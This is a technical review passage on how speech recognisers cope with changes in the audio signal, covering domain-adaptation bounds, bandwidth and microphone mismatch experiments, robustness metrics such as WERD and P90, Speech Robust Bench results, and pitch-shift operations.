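Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a model's error in a new setting. They call the training setting the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. Their theorem covers tasks with two possible answers, and it holds for every model $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal H$, such as all the networks of a given design:

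$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are error rates in the two settings. The other two terms are

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P_S(h\ne h')-P_T(h\ne h')\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the model with the lowest combined error, $\lambda$. In the target setting, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target exceeds that in the source by at most half the divergence $d$. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

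In speech, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on recordings like those in the training set. The divergence measures how much the disagreement between two recognisers could change when the sound changes. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it without transcripts by training a classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it makes no mistakes. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single model for both settings, and measuring it requires transcripts from both.

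The "seat" and "feet" example has only two answers, so the theorem applies to it exactly. The models in the class have one input, which is whether the hiss is strong or weak. The hiss is weak in 40% of the original recordings and in all the filtered ones, so half the divergence is 60%. The model with the lowest total error on both sets writes "feet" for a weak hiss and "seat" for a strong one. Its error is zero before filtering and 60% afterwards, so $\lambda$, the sum of the two, is 60%. Training on the originals produces this same model. The bound for its error on filtered speech is therefore 0 + 60 + 60 = 120%, while its true error is 60%.

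Adding an input flag that marks filtered recordings makes the bound worse, even though it makes better models possible. With the flag, a joint model can output "seat" for filtered recordings, which reduces $\lambda$ to 40%. But the flag also lets models in the class identify every filtered recording, so half the divergence rises to 100% and the bound rises to 140%.

The bound can be similarly uninformative for real recognisers. A large network can easily detect that telephone recordings have nothing above 4,000 Hz. If two networks in the class agree on every 16 kHz recording and disagree on every telephone recording, half the divergence is 100% and the bound allows any error rate. The finite-sample version adds a term that depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. With a VC dimension of one million and a million untranscribed recordings from each setting, that term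 alone exceeds 2,100%.

Later bounds use other measures of divergence, but most also contain a term that nobody can estimate. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of learning bounds and marks 16 as containing such a term. It also lists proofs that learning from unlabelled target data can be impossible under assumptions such as covariate shift.

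The bound is still useful because it shows that a good source model will also do well on the target if the divergence is small and some single model does well on both kinds of speech. When these conditions fail, only experiments can show how much errors will rise. The theorem can't be used to estimate the increase because it has to hold for every model in the class, including the worst as well as those that happen to handle the new sound well.

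### Recognisers trained without telephone speech

*Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) reports a clean early experiment on spoken search queries from smartphones, recorded at 16 kHz. The training data came in two sets, of 72 and 197 hours. Yu and colleagues trained one network on both sets as recorded. They trained a second network of the same design after converting the 197-hour set to 8 kHz, which left only 72 hours of full-band speech. The test recordings came in 16 kHz and 8 kHz versions.

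| Training recordings | WER on 16 kHz speech (%) | WER on 8 kHz speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 16 kHz | 27.5 | 53.5 |
| 72 hours at 16 kHz, 197 hours at 8 kHz | 28.3 | 29.3 |

The missing upper half of the spectrum raised the first network's WER by 26.0 points. Training on converted recordings removed 24.2 of those points (93%) without adding new sentences. The remaining 1.8 points are a rough estimate of the effect of information loss. WER on 16 kHz speech rose by 0.8 points, a small increase considering that the second network was trained on nearly three quarters less full-band speech.

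Part of the mismatch may come from how the input represented the missing frequencies. The networks received 29 mel bands, and for 8 kHz recordings Yu and colleagues set the top seven to zero. The input also included neighbouring frames and rates of change, so this held 231 of the 957 inputs constant. The first network would not have learned from the 16 kHz recordings that zeros in those places meant missing data.

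The two networks also show how little the Ben-David bound predicts. Treating WER as a binary classification error rate, which it isn't, allows a rough comparison. Half the divergence is 100%, because the zeros identify every 8 kHz recording, and $\lambda$ is at most 28.3 + 29.3 = 57.6%. The bound is then about 185% for the first network and 186% for the second, though the second makes only slightly more than half as many errors as the first on 8 kHz speech.

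Newer models show the same pattern, at least for timing. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, tuned Whisper to locate the start and end of each word in a known transcript. When trained only on clean audio, the model misplaced word boundaries by 10.4 milliseconds on average in clean recordings of read sentences and by 16.5 to 17.8 milliseconds in telephone versions of them. Narrowing the frequency band added 6.1 milliseconds to the error, more than compression did. When Zolkepli passed half the training clips through simulated telephone channels, those channels added only 0.4 to 0.9 milliseconds to the error.

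AMR-NB, a codec for mobile calls, was an exception. It was not among the simulated channels, and the error through it was 12.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.5 on clean speech. Adding AMR-NB to the training audio reduced the error only to 12.6. Zolkepli concludes that most of the remaining increase in error comes from information that the codec destroys. This is the right kind of test because it trains the model on the codec before attributing the remaining error to lost information.

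Comparisons between separately built systems are harder to interpret. *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 28.7% on English customer-support calls sampled at 8 kHz, while an in-house model with about one sixteenth as many parameters had 12.3%. The in-house model's training probably matched the calls in vocabulary and topic as well as in sound, so signal mismatch alone probably doesn't explain the 16.4-point difference.

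Even when the training data include similar distortion, noise seems to cause more errors than a narrow bandwidth does. Yu and colleagues also used Aurora 4, a corpus of read newspaper text with added noise and several microphones. A network trained only on clean speech had an average WER of 30.6%, and training on a mixture of clean and distorted speech reduced it to 13.4%. But the network trained on the mixture still had a WER of 20.0% when noise and a different microphone occurred together, compared with 5.6% on clean speech. Mismatch may still explain some of that 14.4-point gap, because the noise was louder on average in the test recordings than in training.

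### What happens inside the network

Yu and colleagues had an explanation for why networks tolerate small changes in the input and fail on large ones. Each unit in their networks applied a sigmoid, which squeezes its input into a value between 0 and 1. If the vector entering layer $\ell$ changes by a small amount $\delta^\ell$, the layer's output changes by approximately

$$\delta^{\ell+1}\approx\operatorname{diag}\big(v^{\ell+1}\circ(1-v^{\ell+1})\big)\,(W^\ell)^{\top}\delta^\ell$$

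where $v^{\ell+1}$ is the layer's output, $W^\ell$ holds its weights and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. The factor $v(1-v)$ is at most 0.25, and it is close to zero for a unit whose output is near 0 or 1. Most weights were small too. In a six-layer network trained on 30 hours of Switchboard, 98% of the weights above the input layer were smaller than 0.5.

Yu and colleagues then measured the largest factor by which each layer could amplify a small change. Averaged over six hours of speech, this factor was below one in every layer, so on average a small change shrinks as it passes up through the layers. The maximum was above one, as it must be for the network to give different labels to two nearly identical sounds on either side of the boundary between two vowels.

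This argument treats the sigmoid as a straight line, which works only for small changes, and removing half the spectrum is too large a change for this. Yu and colleagues tested its effect by feeding 16 kHz and 8 kHz versions of the same speech into both of their bandwidth networks and measuring the distance between the resulting vectors over 40,000 frames.

| Where measured | Network trained at 16 kHz only | Network trained at both rates |
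|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (distance) | 13.28 | 7.32 |
| Layer 3 (distance) | 8.04 | 4.49 |
| Layer 5 (distance) | 9.01 | 5.39 |
| Layer 7 (distance) | 5.27 | 3.12 |
| Output (divergence, in nats) | 2.03 | 0.22 |

The output figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that a network assigns to speech sounds in the 16 kHz and 8 kHz versions. At 2.03 nats, a sound with a high probability in the 16 kHz version gets about 13% of that probability in the 8 kHz version on a typical frame, compared with about 80% at 0.22 nats.

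The distances only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that mixed training taught the network to treat the difference in bandwidth as irrelevant and to suppress it over many layers. Between the first and seventh layers, the distance shrinks by a factor of 2.5 in the network trained at 16 kHz and by 2.3 in the mixed network, so the mixed network's upper layers are no better at shrinking it. Most of its advantage in distance is already there after the first layer. The two networks' distances at layer 7 differ by a factor of 1.7, but their output divergences differ by a factor of 9, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

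They conclude more broadly that networks can't extrapolate to sound that differs substantially from the training examples. This is a little too strong, since the first network still recognised many of the words in 8 kHz speech. Training doesn't have to include the exact channel to help. Zolkepli's simulated telephone channels also reduced the timing error on two codecs that were not among them, by 4.0 milliseconds on average.

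Current encoders are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to its input, so the sigmoid argument doesn't carry over directly, though the pattern partly does. In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) made two altered copies of each LibriSpeech test recording, using random combinations of noise, volume changes, blanked-out stretches and pitch shifts of up to four semitones. At each layer, they measured how well the vector for a frame in one copy matched the vector for the same frame in the other copy, compared with the vectors for other frames.

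In HuBERT and WavLM, another encoder that learns from untranscribed speech, the match became good within the first fifth of the layers and stayed good. In wav2vec 2.0, it was good in the middle layers but much worse in the last two, where the average loss rose from 1.0 to 3.0. Deeper layers are therefore not always more stable, and the training objective probably matters. WavLM learns partly by predicting labels for clean speech from noisy input, and its deeper layers became less sensitive to both noise and pitch shifts. Blanked-out stretches stayed difficult at every depth in WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suggest that the models can compensate for distorted sound but struggle to recover missing sound, which resembles the distinction between mismatch and information loss.

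A recogniser can be robust without discarding information about the recording conditions. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to identify 50 kinds of background sound from the vectors at each layer of Whisper and other recognisers. In the other recognisers, the classifiers were less accurate on the deeper layers. Whisper's deepest layer still contained much of this information, yet its WER rose least when such sounds were mixed with speech. The researchers conclude that Whisper first identifies the noise and then takes it into account when transcribing the speech.

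If so, Whisper produces something like its own flag for filtered recordings, which a model that discarded the recording conditions could not do. However, the evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Whisper tended to be more robust to the kinds of sound that the classifiers could identify, though it still failed on some of them.

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Whisper-large-v3. A simple classifier separated "clean" from "noisy" recordings most accurately at layer 27 of the encoder's 32, with 90.0% accuracy. But the labels came from LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" parts, so the classifier may be detecting speakers who are hard to recognise rather than noise.

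How far a sound moves a network's internal vectors can also be a misleading measure of how much it harms recognition. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) added the same sounds to recordings either during speech or only in the pauses, and tested eight encoders without retraining them. When the added sound was 20 decibels quieter than the speech, continuous sounds raised WER by 5.6 points during speech and by 0.5 points in the pauses. Yet the sounds in the pauses moved the average of the encoder's vectors further.

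Kovalev and Manocha offer a geometric explanation. Suppose that the part of the model that makes the decision computes a score $w^{\top}e+b$ from the encoder's vector $e$. If noise changes the vector to $e'$, the score changes by

$$w^{\top}(e'-e)$$

Only the part of a change that lies along $w$ affects the score, so a large change can leave the score the same and a small one may reverse the decision. They haven't yet tested whether this explains their results, but it would also fit the results from the bandwidth networks, where a modest difference in distance went with a ninefold difference at the output. Distance still helps predict the damage when the timing of the noise is the same. When sounds were added throughout the recordings, those that moved the vectors further usually did more damage, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 across four tasks.

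### Eight microphones, one speaker

*Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that mismatch is the main problem. The study used a corpus of Hakka, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan, in which eight microphones recorded every utterance at the same time, so each microphone has about 183 hours of the same speakers saying the same words. Huang and colleagues tuned a small Whisper model separately on each microphone's recordings and tested each version on all eight. The table gives the character error rates for five of the microphones, and its last row shows a model tuned on every microphone except the webcam.

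| Tuned on | Condenser (%) | Lavalier (%) | iPhone (%) | Android phone (%) | Webcam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser | 1.64 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 2.54 | 4.40 |
| Lavalier | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 3.44 |
| iPhone | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 1.73 | 3.19 |
| Android phone | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 3.08 |
| Webcam | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 2.32 |
| All except webcam | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 2.48 |

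Huang and colleagues found that the webcam had the highest error rate whichever microphone they used for tuning. They argue that if mismatch were the main cause, each model would do best on the microphone it was tuned with. Since this doesn't happen, they attribute the errors mainly to fixed properties of each microphone's signal.

That test compares figures along a row, which confuses the effect of mismatch with the difficulty of the recordings. The webcam-tuned model does better on the condenser microphone than on the webcam because condenser recordings are easier, regardless of mismatch. Comparing figures down the webcam column shows that tuning on the webcam helps a great deal with webcam recordings. The error rate is 2.32% after tuning on the webcam and between 2.90% and 4.40% after tuning on any other single microphone. Even the model tuned on seven microphones, with seven times as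 many recordings, has a higher error rate of 2.48%.

Tuning on webcam instead of condenser recordings cuts the webcam error by 2.08 percentage points. Not all of this comes from reducing mismatch, because the switch also cuts the condenser error, from 1.64% to 1.14%. The gap between the two microphones' error rates is a fairer measure. It is 2.76 points for the condenser-tuned model and 1.18 points for the webcam-tuned one, so the choice of tuning data accounts for 57% of the gap. The other 43% remains after tuning on the webcam, and the model still makes twice as many errors on webcam recordings as on condenser recordings of the same words. Huang and colleagues are therefore right that mismatch with the tuning data explains only part of the increase in errors.

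Oddly, the webcam-tuned model is the best of the eight on every microphone, while the condenser-tuned model is the worst on every microphone, including its own. Matching the training sound to the test sound evidently isn't always best. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that mismatched training can give better results in supervised learning whatever the target function. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, argue similarly for training on a different mixture of data from the one in the test. Poor recordings may have made the webcam-tuned model learn more about which Hakka words follow which, or may simply have reduced overfitting. The microphone experiment doesn't directly support either explanation.

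The remaining 43% has a further problem, because Huang and colleagues tuned only the decoder. All eight models therefore kept OpenAI's original encoder. If OpenAI's training recordings sounded more like those from a condenser microphone than those from this webcam, the encoder would handle webcam speech worse in all eight models. The microphones would then rank in the same order whatever the tuning data, and mismatch would still be the cause.

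Their later results show that the encoder was part of the problem. After they also adapted the encoder with small added layers, using no webcam recordings, and tuned the decoder to match, the webcam error fell to 1.70% and the condenser error to 0.90%. This reduced the gap between the microphones from the original 2.76 points to 0.80, and training the encoder on webcam speech might narrow it further.

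## How robustness to signal changes is measured

Robustness can mean that a recogniser makes few errors on altered speech, or that altering the speech adds few errors. The choice of measure can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Errors, added errors and relative increase

The simplest measure is the WER on altered speech. Subtracting the WER on the original recordings gives the WER degradation (WERD), and dividing that by the original WER gives the relative degradation:

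$$\text{WERD}=\text{WER}_{\text{shift}}-\text{WER}_{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{relative degradation}=\frac{\text{WERD}}{\text{WER}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a telephone line raises model A's WER from 2% to 8% and model B's from 10% to 15%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER on telephone speech | 8% | 15% | A |
| WERD | 6 points | 5 points | B |
| Relative degradation | 300% | 50% | B |

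A is the better choice for transcribing telephone calls. If A's WER on telephone speech were 6%, A would also have the lower WERD, but B would still have the lower relative degradation, at 50% compared with 200% for A.

A much worse recogniser can have a lower WERD, and so count as more robust. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) silenced 30% of each recording in a corpus of American speakers reading set sentences. The WER of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 32.2% to 58.9%, and that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. The WERD is 26.8 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 29.2 for Qwen3-ASR. It is lower for wav2vec 2.0 partly because that model already got about a third of the words wrong, so it had fewer correct words to lose. Ignoring inserted words, wav2vec 2.0 lost roughly 39% of the words it had previously got right, and Qwen3-ASR lost roughly 31%.

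Comparisons between groups of speakers have the same problem. Of the nine models Ginjala and colleagues tested, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers, at 8.5%, but also the largest relative gap between Black and White speakers, because its WER for White speakers was only 2.8%. They recommend reporting both absolute and relative figures, which seems right for signal changes too. WERD is most useful for comparing how different changes affect one model, because the clean WER stays the same.

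### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) uses WERD to compare recognisers across a wide range of changes. Its 114 perturbations, applied to English audiobooks, TED talks and Spanish audiobooks, include background noise, echoes, filters, volume changes, sound effects and deliberate attacks. Most come in four severities. For example, pitch shifts range from a quarter of an octave to a full octave, and the low-pass filter's cutoff falls from 4,000 Hz to 500 Hz. The benchmark also includes accented speech, synthetic speech, and recordings of meetings and dinner parties.

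The table gives the main English results. The middle column is an average WERD weighted by difficulty, and the last is the average WERD under attack. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Ordinary changes (weighted WERD) | Attacks (WERD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 29.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 15.4 | 30.1 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0 | 15.9 | 39.8 |
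| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 38.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 33.5 | 25.3 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 23.8 |

NVIDIA's Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time but came fifth here, while Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first. The average in the middle column covers nine categories. Two of them, meetings and dinner parties, also differ in speaking style, and they make up 65% of Whisper large-v2's total. Averaging only the five categories that cover noise, room acoustics, filters and effects gives 5.2 for Whisper large-v2, 6.5 for Parakeet RNN-T and 11.1 for Canary, so Canary is still fifth.

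A single category can also determine a model's rank. In Spanish, Canary had the lowest clean WER of the six models tested, at 3.2%, but the worst average under ordinary changes. Accented speech raised its WER by about 205 points, which is possible only with many inserted words. Without the accent category, Canary would rank second.

Shah and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust, but that the number of hours of training data made little difference. Size helped within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, though not within HuBERT. The finding about data is less secure because the models also differ in other ways. Nine of the English models are versions of Whisper, with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, all trained on at least 563,000 hours, so the models with the most data include some of the smallest. The models with less data differ from Whisper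 in design and in the kind of recordings they were trained on. Isolating the effect of data would require training one design on different amounts of similar speech.

### Weighting errors by difficulty

The weighted figure divides the WERD for each change $s$ by an estimate of how difficult the change is, so that errors on mildly altered speech count for more:

$$\text{NWERD}_s\propto\frac{\text{WERD}_s}{D_s}$$

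Shah and colleagues call this the normalised WERD. The difficulty $D_s$ combines two automatic estimates of how much worse the altered recording sounds. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings from the altered recording alone, while PESQ compares that recording with the original. Shah and colleagues rescale both scores to have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, with higher scores meaning worse sound.

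Adjusting for sound quality is a rough way to allow for information loss, since a change that ruins the sound should cause errors in every model. But sound quality is a poor guide to how much information about the words survives, especially for pitch shifts. Under PESQ, the degradation score is 85.7 for a rise of a quarter of an octave, 86.3 for a full octave, and 86.1 for white noise as loud as the speech. Pitch shifts probably score this high because they move every harmonic away from its place in the original, even if the words stay clear. Downward shifts score about the same, except for an odd 55.5 at three quarters of an octave.

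The benchmark therefore gives less weight to errors caused by pitch shifts. The quarter-octave rise in pitch has a difficulty of only 32.2 by DNSMOS but a combined difficulty of 58.0, so the same errors would count 1.8 times as much with DNSMOS alone. The benchmark similarly reduces the weight of errors caused by speed changes. Canary was unusually sensitive to both pitch and speed, so the weighting probably makes it look more robust than it is.

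The choice of scale also affects how much each error counts. A mild treble boost has a difficulty of 11.6, so an error after it counts five times as much as an error after the quarter-octave rise. If Shah and colleagues had set the mean difficulty at 100 instead of 50, the two difficulties would be 61.6 and 108.0, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.8 with the same recordings and models.

Listeners' transcription errors would be a better measure of difficulty. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people check samples from WildASR, a benchmark of altered and unusual speech in four languages, and found an average human error rate of 4.7%. This average is a useful reference for the benchmark as a whole, but it can't be used to weight each change separately.

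### Average and worst cases

A new microphone or a noisy street changes the signal without regard to which recogniser is listening. An adversarial attack uses the recogniser's own weights to search for the added noise that will cause the most errors. For a recording $x$ and added noise $\delta$, the two cases correspond to different quantities:

$$R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 10^{-s/20}\|x\|}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)$$

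Here $s$ is the lowest permitted signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. When $s = 40$, the noise has at most a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The first quantity averages over noise that occurs by chance, while the second depends only on the most harmful noise within the limit. A model can therefore have a low average and still fail completely on a few very unlikely sounds.

Shah and colleagues used two attacks, one that computes separate noise for each recording and one that finds a single noise pattern to add to all recordings. The models that performed best under ordinary signal changes did only moderately well against these attacks. Of the models in the table, wav2vec 2.0 large had the worst result for ordinary changes but the best for attacks.

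Wav2vec 2.0's advantage is narrower than the overall average suggests. Noise computed for each recording raised its WER by 31.1 points, compared with 53.6 for Whisper large-v2. But the single pattern raised wav2vec 2.0's WER by 16.6 points, the most of the nine models, and Whisper large-v2's by only 6.2. Even with noise computed for each recording, the whole advantage comes from the TED talks, where the increases were 17.9 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 63.6 for Whisper. On LibriSpeech they were nearly equal, at 44.3 and 43.6. The results show that ordinary robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to attack, but they don't identify a model that resists attacks in general. A search can miss the most harmful noise, so the measured increases are lower limits on the worst case.

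For most users, the average is the relevant figure, because nobody is designing noise to defeat their recogniser. The worst case matters when someone has a reason to design such noise, for instance to get a harmful voice command past a filter.

### The worst tenth of utterances

An average can also hide failures that occur by chance. Suppose two recognisers are tested on the same 100 sentences, all of equal length. The first gets 10% of the words wrong in every sentence. The second transcribes 85 sentences perfectly and gets two thirds of the words wrong in each of the other 15. Both have an average WER of 10%, but the second is much more likely to ruin an instruction.

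Tail measures distinguish these cases. The 90th percentile of WER, or P90, is the error rate that the worst tenth of utterances reach or exceed. It is 10% for the first recogniser and 67% for the second. Tay and colleagues plot P90 against the strength of a distortion and use a standard algorithm to find the point where the curve starts to rise faster, which they call the P90 elbow.

As an example, Tay and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio, a speech-input language model, on read sentences with increasing reverberation. Overall WER rose gradually, while P90 rose faster and results varied more between utterances. They suggest using the elbow as a practical limit, beyond which a voice assistant could ask the speaker to repeat the sentence instead of acting on a doubtful transcript.

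The elbow is expressed in units of the distortion, such as seconds of reverberation, so an elbow for reverberation can't be compared with one for clipping. Its precision is also limited by the spacing between the levels tested. P90 doesn't reflect failures that affect fewer than a tenth of utterances. If 8 of the 100 sentences are entirely wrong and the rest are perfect, P90 is zero but the average WER is 8%, so it makes sense to report both.

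### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

Better recognisers usually do better on altered speech as well, so a low WER under shift may only reflect good recognition in general. Effective robustness is an attempt to remove this part. Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020, and *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, applies it to speech. One way to calculate it is to fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the shifted WER of ordinary models from their clean WER, then measure how far a new model falls below the prediction:

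$$\rho(h)=\beta\big(\text{WER}_{\text{clean}}(h)\big)-\text{WER}_{\text{shift}}(h)$$

If ordinary models follow the line $\beta(w)=4+1.5w$, the predicted telephone WERs for models A and B above are 7% and 19%. Their actual WERs are 8% and 15%, so A's effective robustness is −1 point and B's is +4 points. Ordinary progress on clean speech would not explain B's result, which makes B interesting to a researcher looking for better training methods, although it still makes almost twice as many errors as A on the telephone.

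Two models with the same clean WER can be compared directly on other test sets, without a curve. The Whisper paper does this with Whisper large-v2 and a wav2vec 2.0 model, which both have a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. On 13 other English test sets, wav2vec 2.0 had an average WER of 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On Switchboard's telephone calls, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 28.3% and Whisper 13.8%. The smallest Whisper model had a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other sets.

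However, this comparison is biased in Whisper's favour. The wav2vec 2.0 model was trained on LibriSpeech's training recordings. Whisper was not, yet it scored equally well on LibriSpeech, which suggests that it is the better recogniser overall. The other test sets also differ from LibriSpeech in vocabulary and speaking style, so the 16.5-point gap measures more than robustness to signal changes.

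How well clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift depends on the training and the shift. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, tested this with 40 small networks that recognise 35 spoken commands. For networks trained on clean recordings, clean accuracy explained 71% of the variation in accuracy under noise ($R^2=0.71$). After training with noise, it explained more than 87%, and networks that differed slightly in clean accuracy differed even less under noise. The correlation was weaker for new speakers from other corpora. The correlation almost disappeared when the networks received HuBERT's vectors as input, because they all did about equally well.

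Their results also show that measures built only on the gap between clean and shifted accuracy can mislead. Baranger and Maison divide each network's old gap by its new one, subtract one and average the results. By this measure, training with environmental noise scored 30.4 on commands from Common Voice, which would indicate an enormous improvement. However, the networks' clean and Common Voice accuracies had fallen by a combined six percentage points on average. If one network's two accuracies are almost equal after training, its ratio becomes huge and dominates the average, whether or not the network recognises more words.

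### Newer recognisers

The leading models in Speech Robust Bench date from 2022 to 2024. Tests from 2026 show lower error rates but the same problem of changing ranks. *Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent systems on NOIZEUS, a set of about 1,000 noisy English recordings. The table gives WER in percent at four signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 dB, the noise is as strong as the speech.

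| System | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.88 | 3.20 | 17.72 | 54.91 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.96 | 3.41 | 8.47 | 23.97 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 2.17 | 3.93 | 12.55 | 34.71 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.64 | 6.15 | 20.56 | 62.40 |
| Parakeet v3 | 3.15 | 5.99 | 14.67 | 38.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.52 | 18.49 | 24.48 | 55.78 |

Qwen2.5-Omni has the lowest WER of these systems at 15 and 10 dB, but at 0 dB it makes more than twice as many errors as Qwen3-ASR. The test set is so small that the differences at 15 dB amount to only a few words, but those at 0 dB are far too large to dismiss. Results at one severity are therefore a poor guide to results at others. Xie and colleagues also observe that the type of error changes at a WER of about 30%. Below that, the model mostly confuses one word with another, and above it, the model omits whole sentences or adds text that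 nobody spoke.

Speech models make more errors when several signal changes are combined. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British speech to financial voice assistants, the average WER was 6.0% on clean recordings, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a telephone channel, and 28.6% when several conditions occurred together. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most robust system in that study and in Ginjala and colleagues' tests. It also had the lowest average WER of the existing systems that Xie and colleagues compared across three noisy test sets.

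Results on clean speech can be even more misleading for languages with less training data. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) compared OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual model, with a model built for Amharic. The multilingual model was better on studio speech, with a WER of 31.6% against 40.6%. Under wideband telephone conditions, its WER rose to 84.3%, while the Amharic model's rose only to 49.3%.

### Test sets that models have learned

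All these measures assume that the clean WER reflects ordinary recognition. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found reason to doubt this for some leading models. They looked for places where the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, disagree with the audio, and found such errors in about 3% of the reference words. For instance, the references regularly leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President".

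The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, were also the six that reproduced these errors most often, in 18% to 30% of cases. They include Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 and Cohere Transcribe, which each lead their type of model on the public leaderboard. Models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced the errors in at most 10% of cases. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, many of the models transcribed the audio more faithfully, so they must have been responding partly to the sound of the benchmark recordings.

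Altering such a test set can distort the result in either direction. If the reference errors affect 3% of words, a model that reproduces 30% of them lowers its clean WER by about 0.9 points. If added noise makes the model transcribe those words correctly, its measured WER rises by 0.9 points even though its transcripts have become more accurate, and this rise is included in the WERD as degradation. If the model still reproduces the errors under noise, its WER on altered speech is too low instead. Lebryk and colleagues found that noise stopped some models from reproducing reference errors, while others continued to do so under noise and reverberation.

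Speech models appear to have memorized parts of LibriSpeech, on which much of Speech Robust Bench depends. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced a spoken number in LibriSpeech recordings, the top models still wrote the exact number about 40% of the time. Some of these may be good guesses from context, but several models also did slightly better on the public test sets than on new recordings from the same sources. A benchmark that alters unpublished recordings would avoid most of this problem.

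## Changes in pitch, formants and speaking rate

"Pitch shift" and "speed change" are loose names for several operations. Software can change f0 without moving the formants, move the formants without changing f0, or multiply both by the same factor while keeping the recording's length. It can also resample the recording, which, like playing a tape faster, multiplies every frequency by some factor and divides every duration by the same factor. A recogniser may work well after one of these operations and fail after another, so a benchmark result is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

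### What pitch-shift software does

The table shows the effect of each operation, with a factor of 1.5, on a two-second recording of an average man (f0 115 Hz) saying "aw" (first formant 570 Hz). The last row shows a tempo change, which alters only the duration.

| Operation | f0 (Hz) | First formant (Hz) | Duration (s) | Software that does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 alone | 173 | 570 | 2.00 | WORLD, Praat |
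| Formants alone | 115 | 855 | 2.00 | WORLD, Praat |
| Both, at fixed duration | 173 | 855 | 2.00 | torchaudio PitchShift, SoX pitch |
| Resampling | 173 | 855 | 1.33 | torchaudio Speed, SoX speed |
| Tempo alone | 115 | 570 | 1.33 | SoX tempo |

The most convenient pitch-shift functions also move the formants. To raise a two-second clip by an octave, torchaudio stretches it to four seconds without changing any frequency, then resamples it back to two seconds, which doubles all the frequencies, including those of the formants. SoX uses a different stretching method but also resamples afterwards. Changing the pitch alone requires a program such as WORLD or Praat, which handles pitch and the shape of the spectrum separately.

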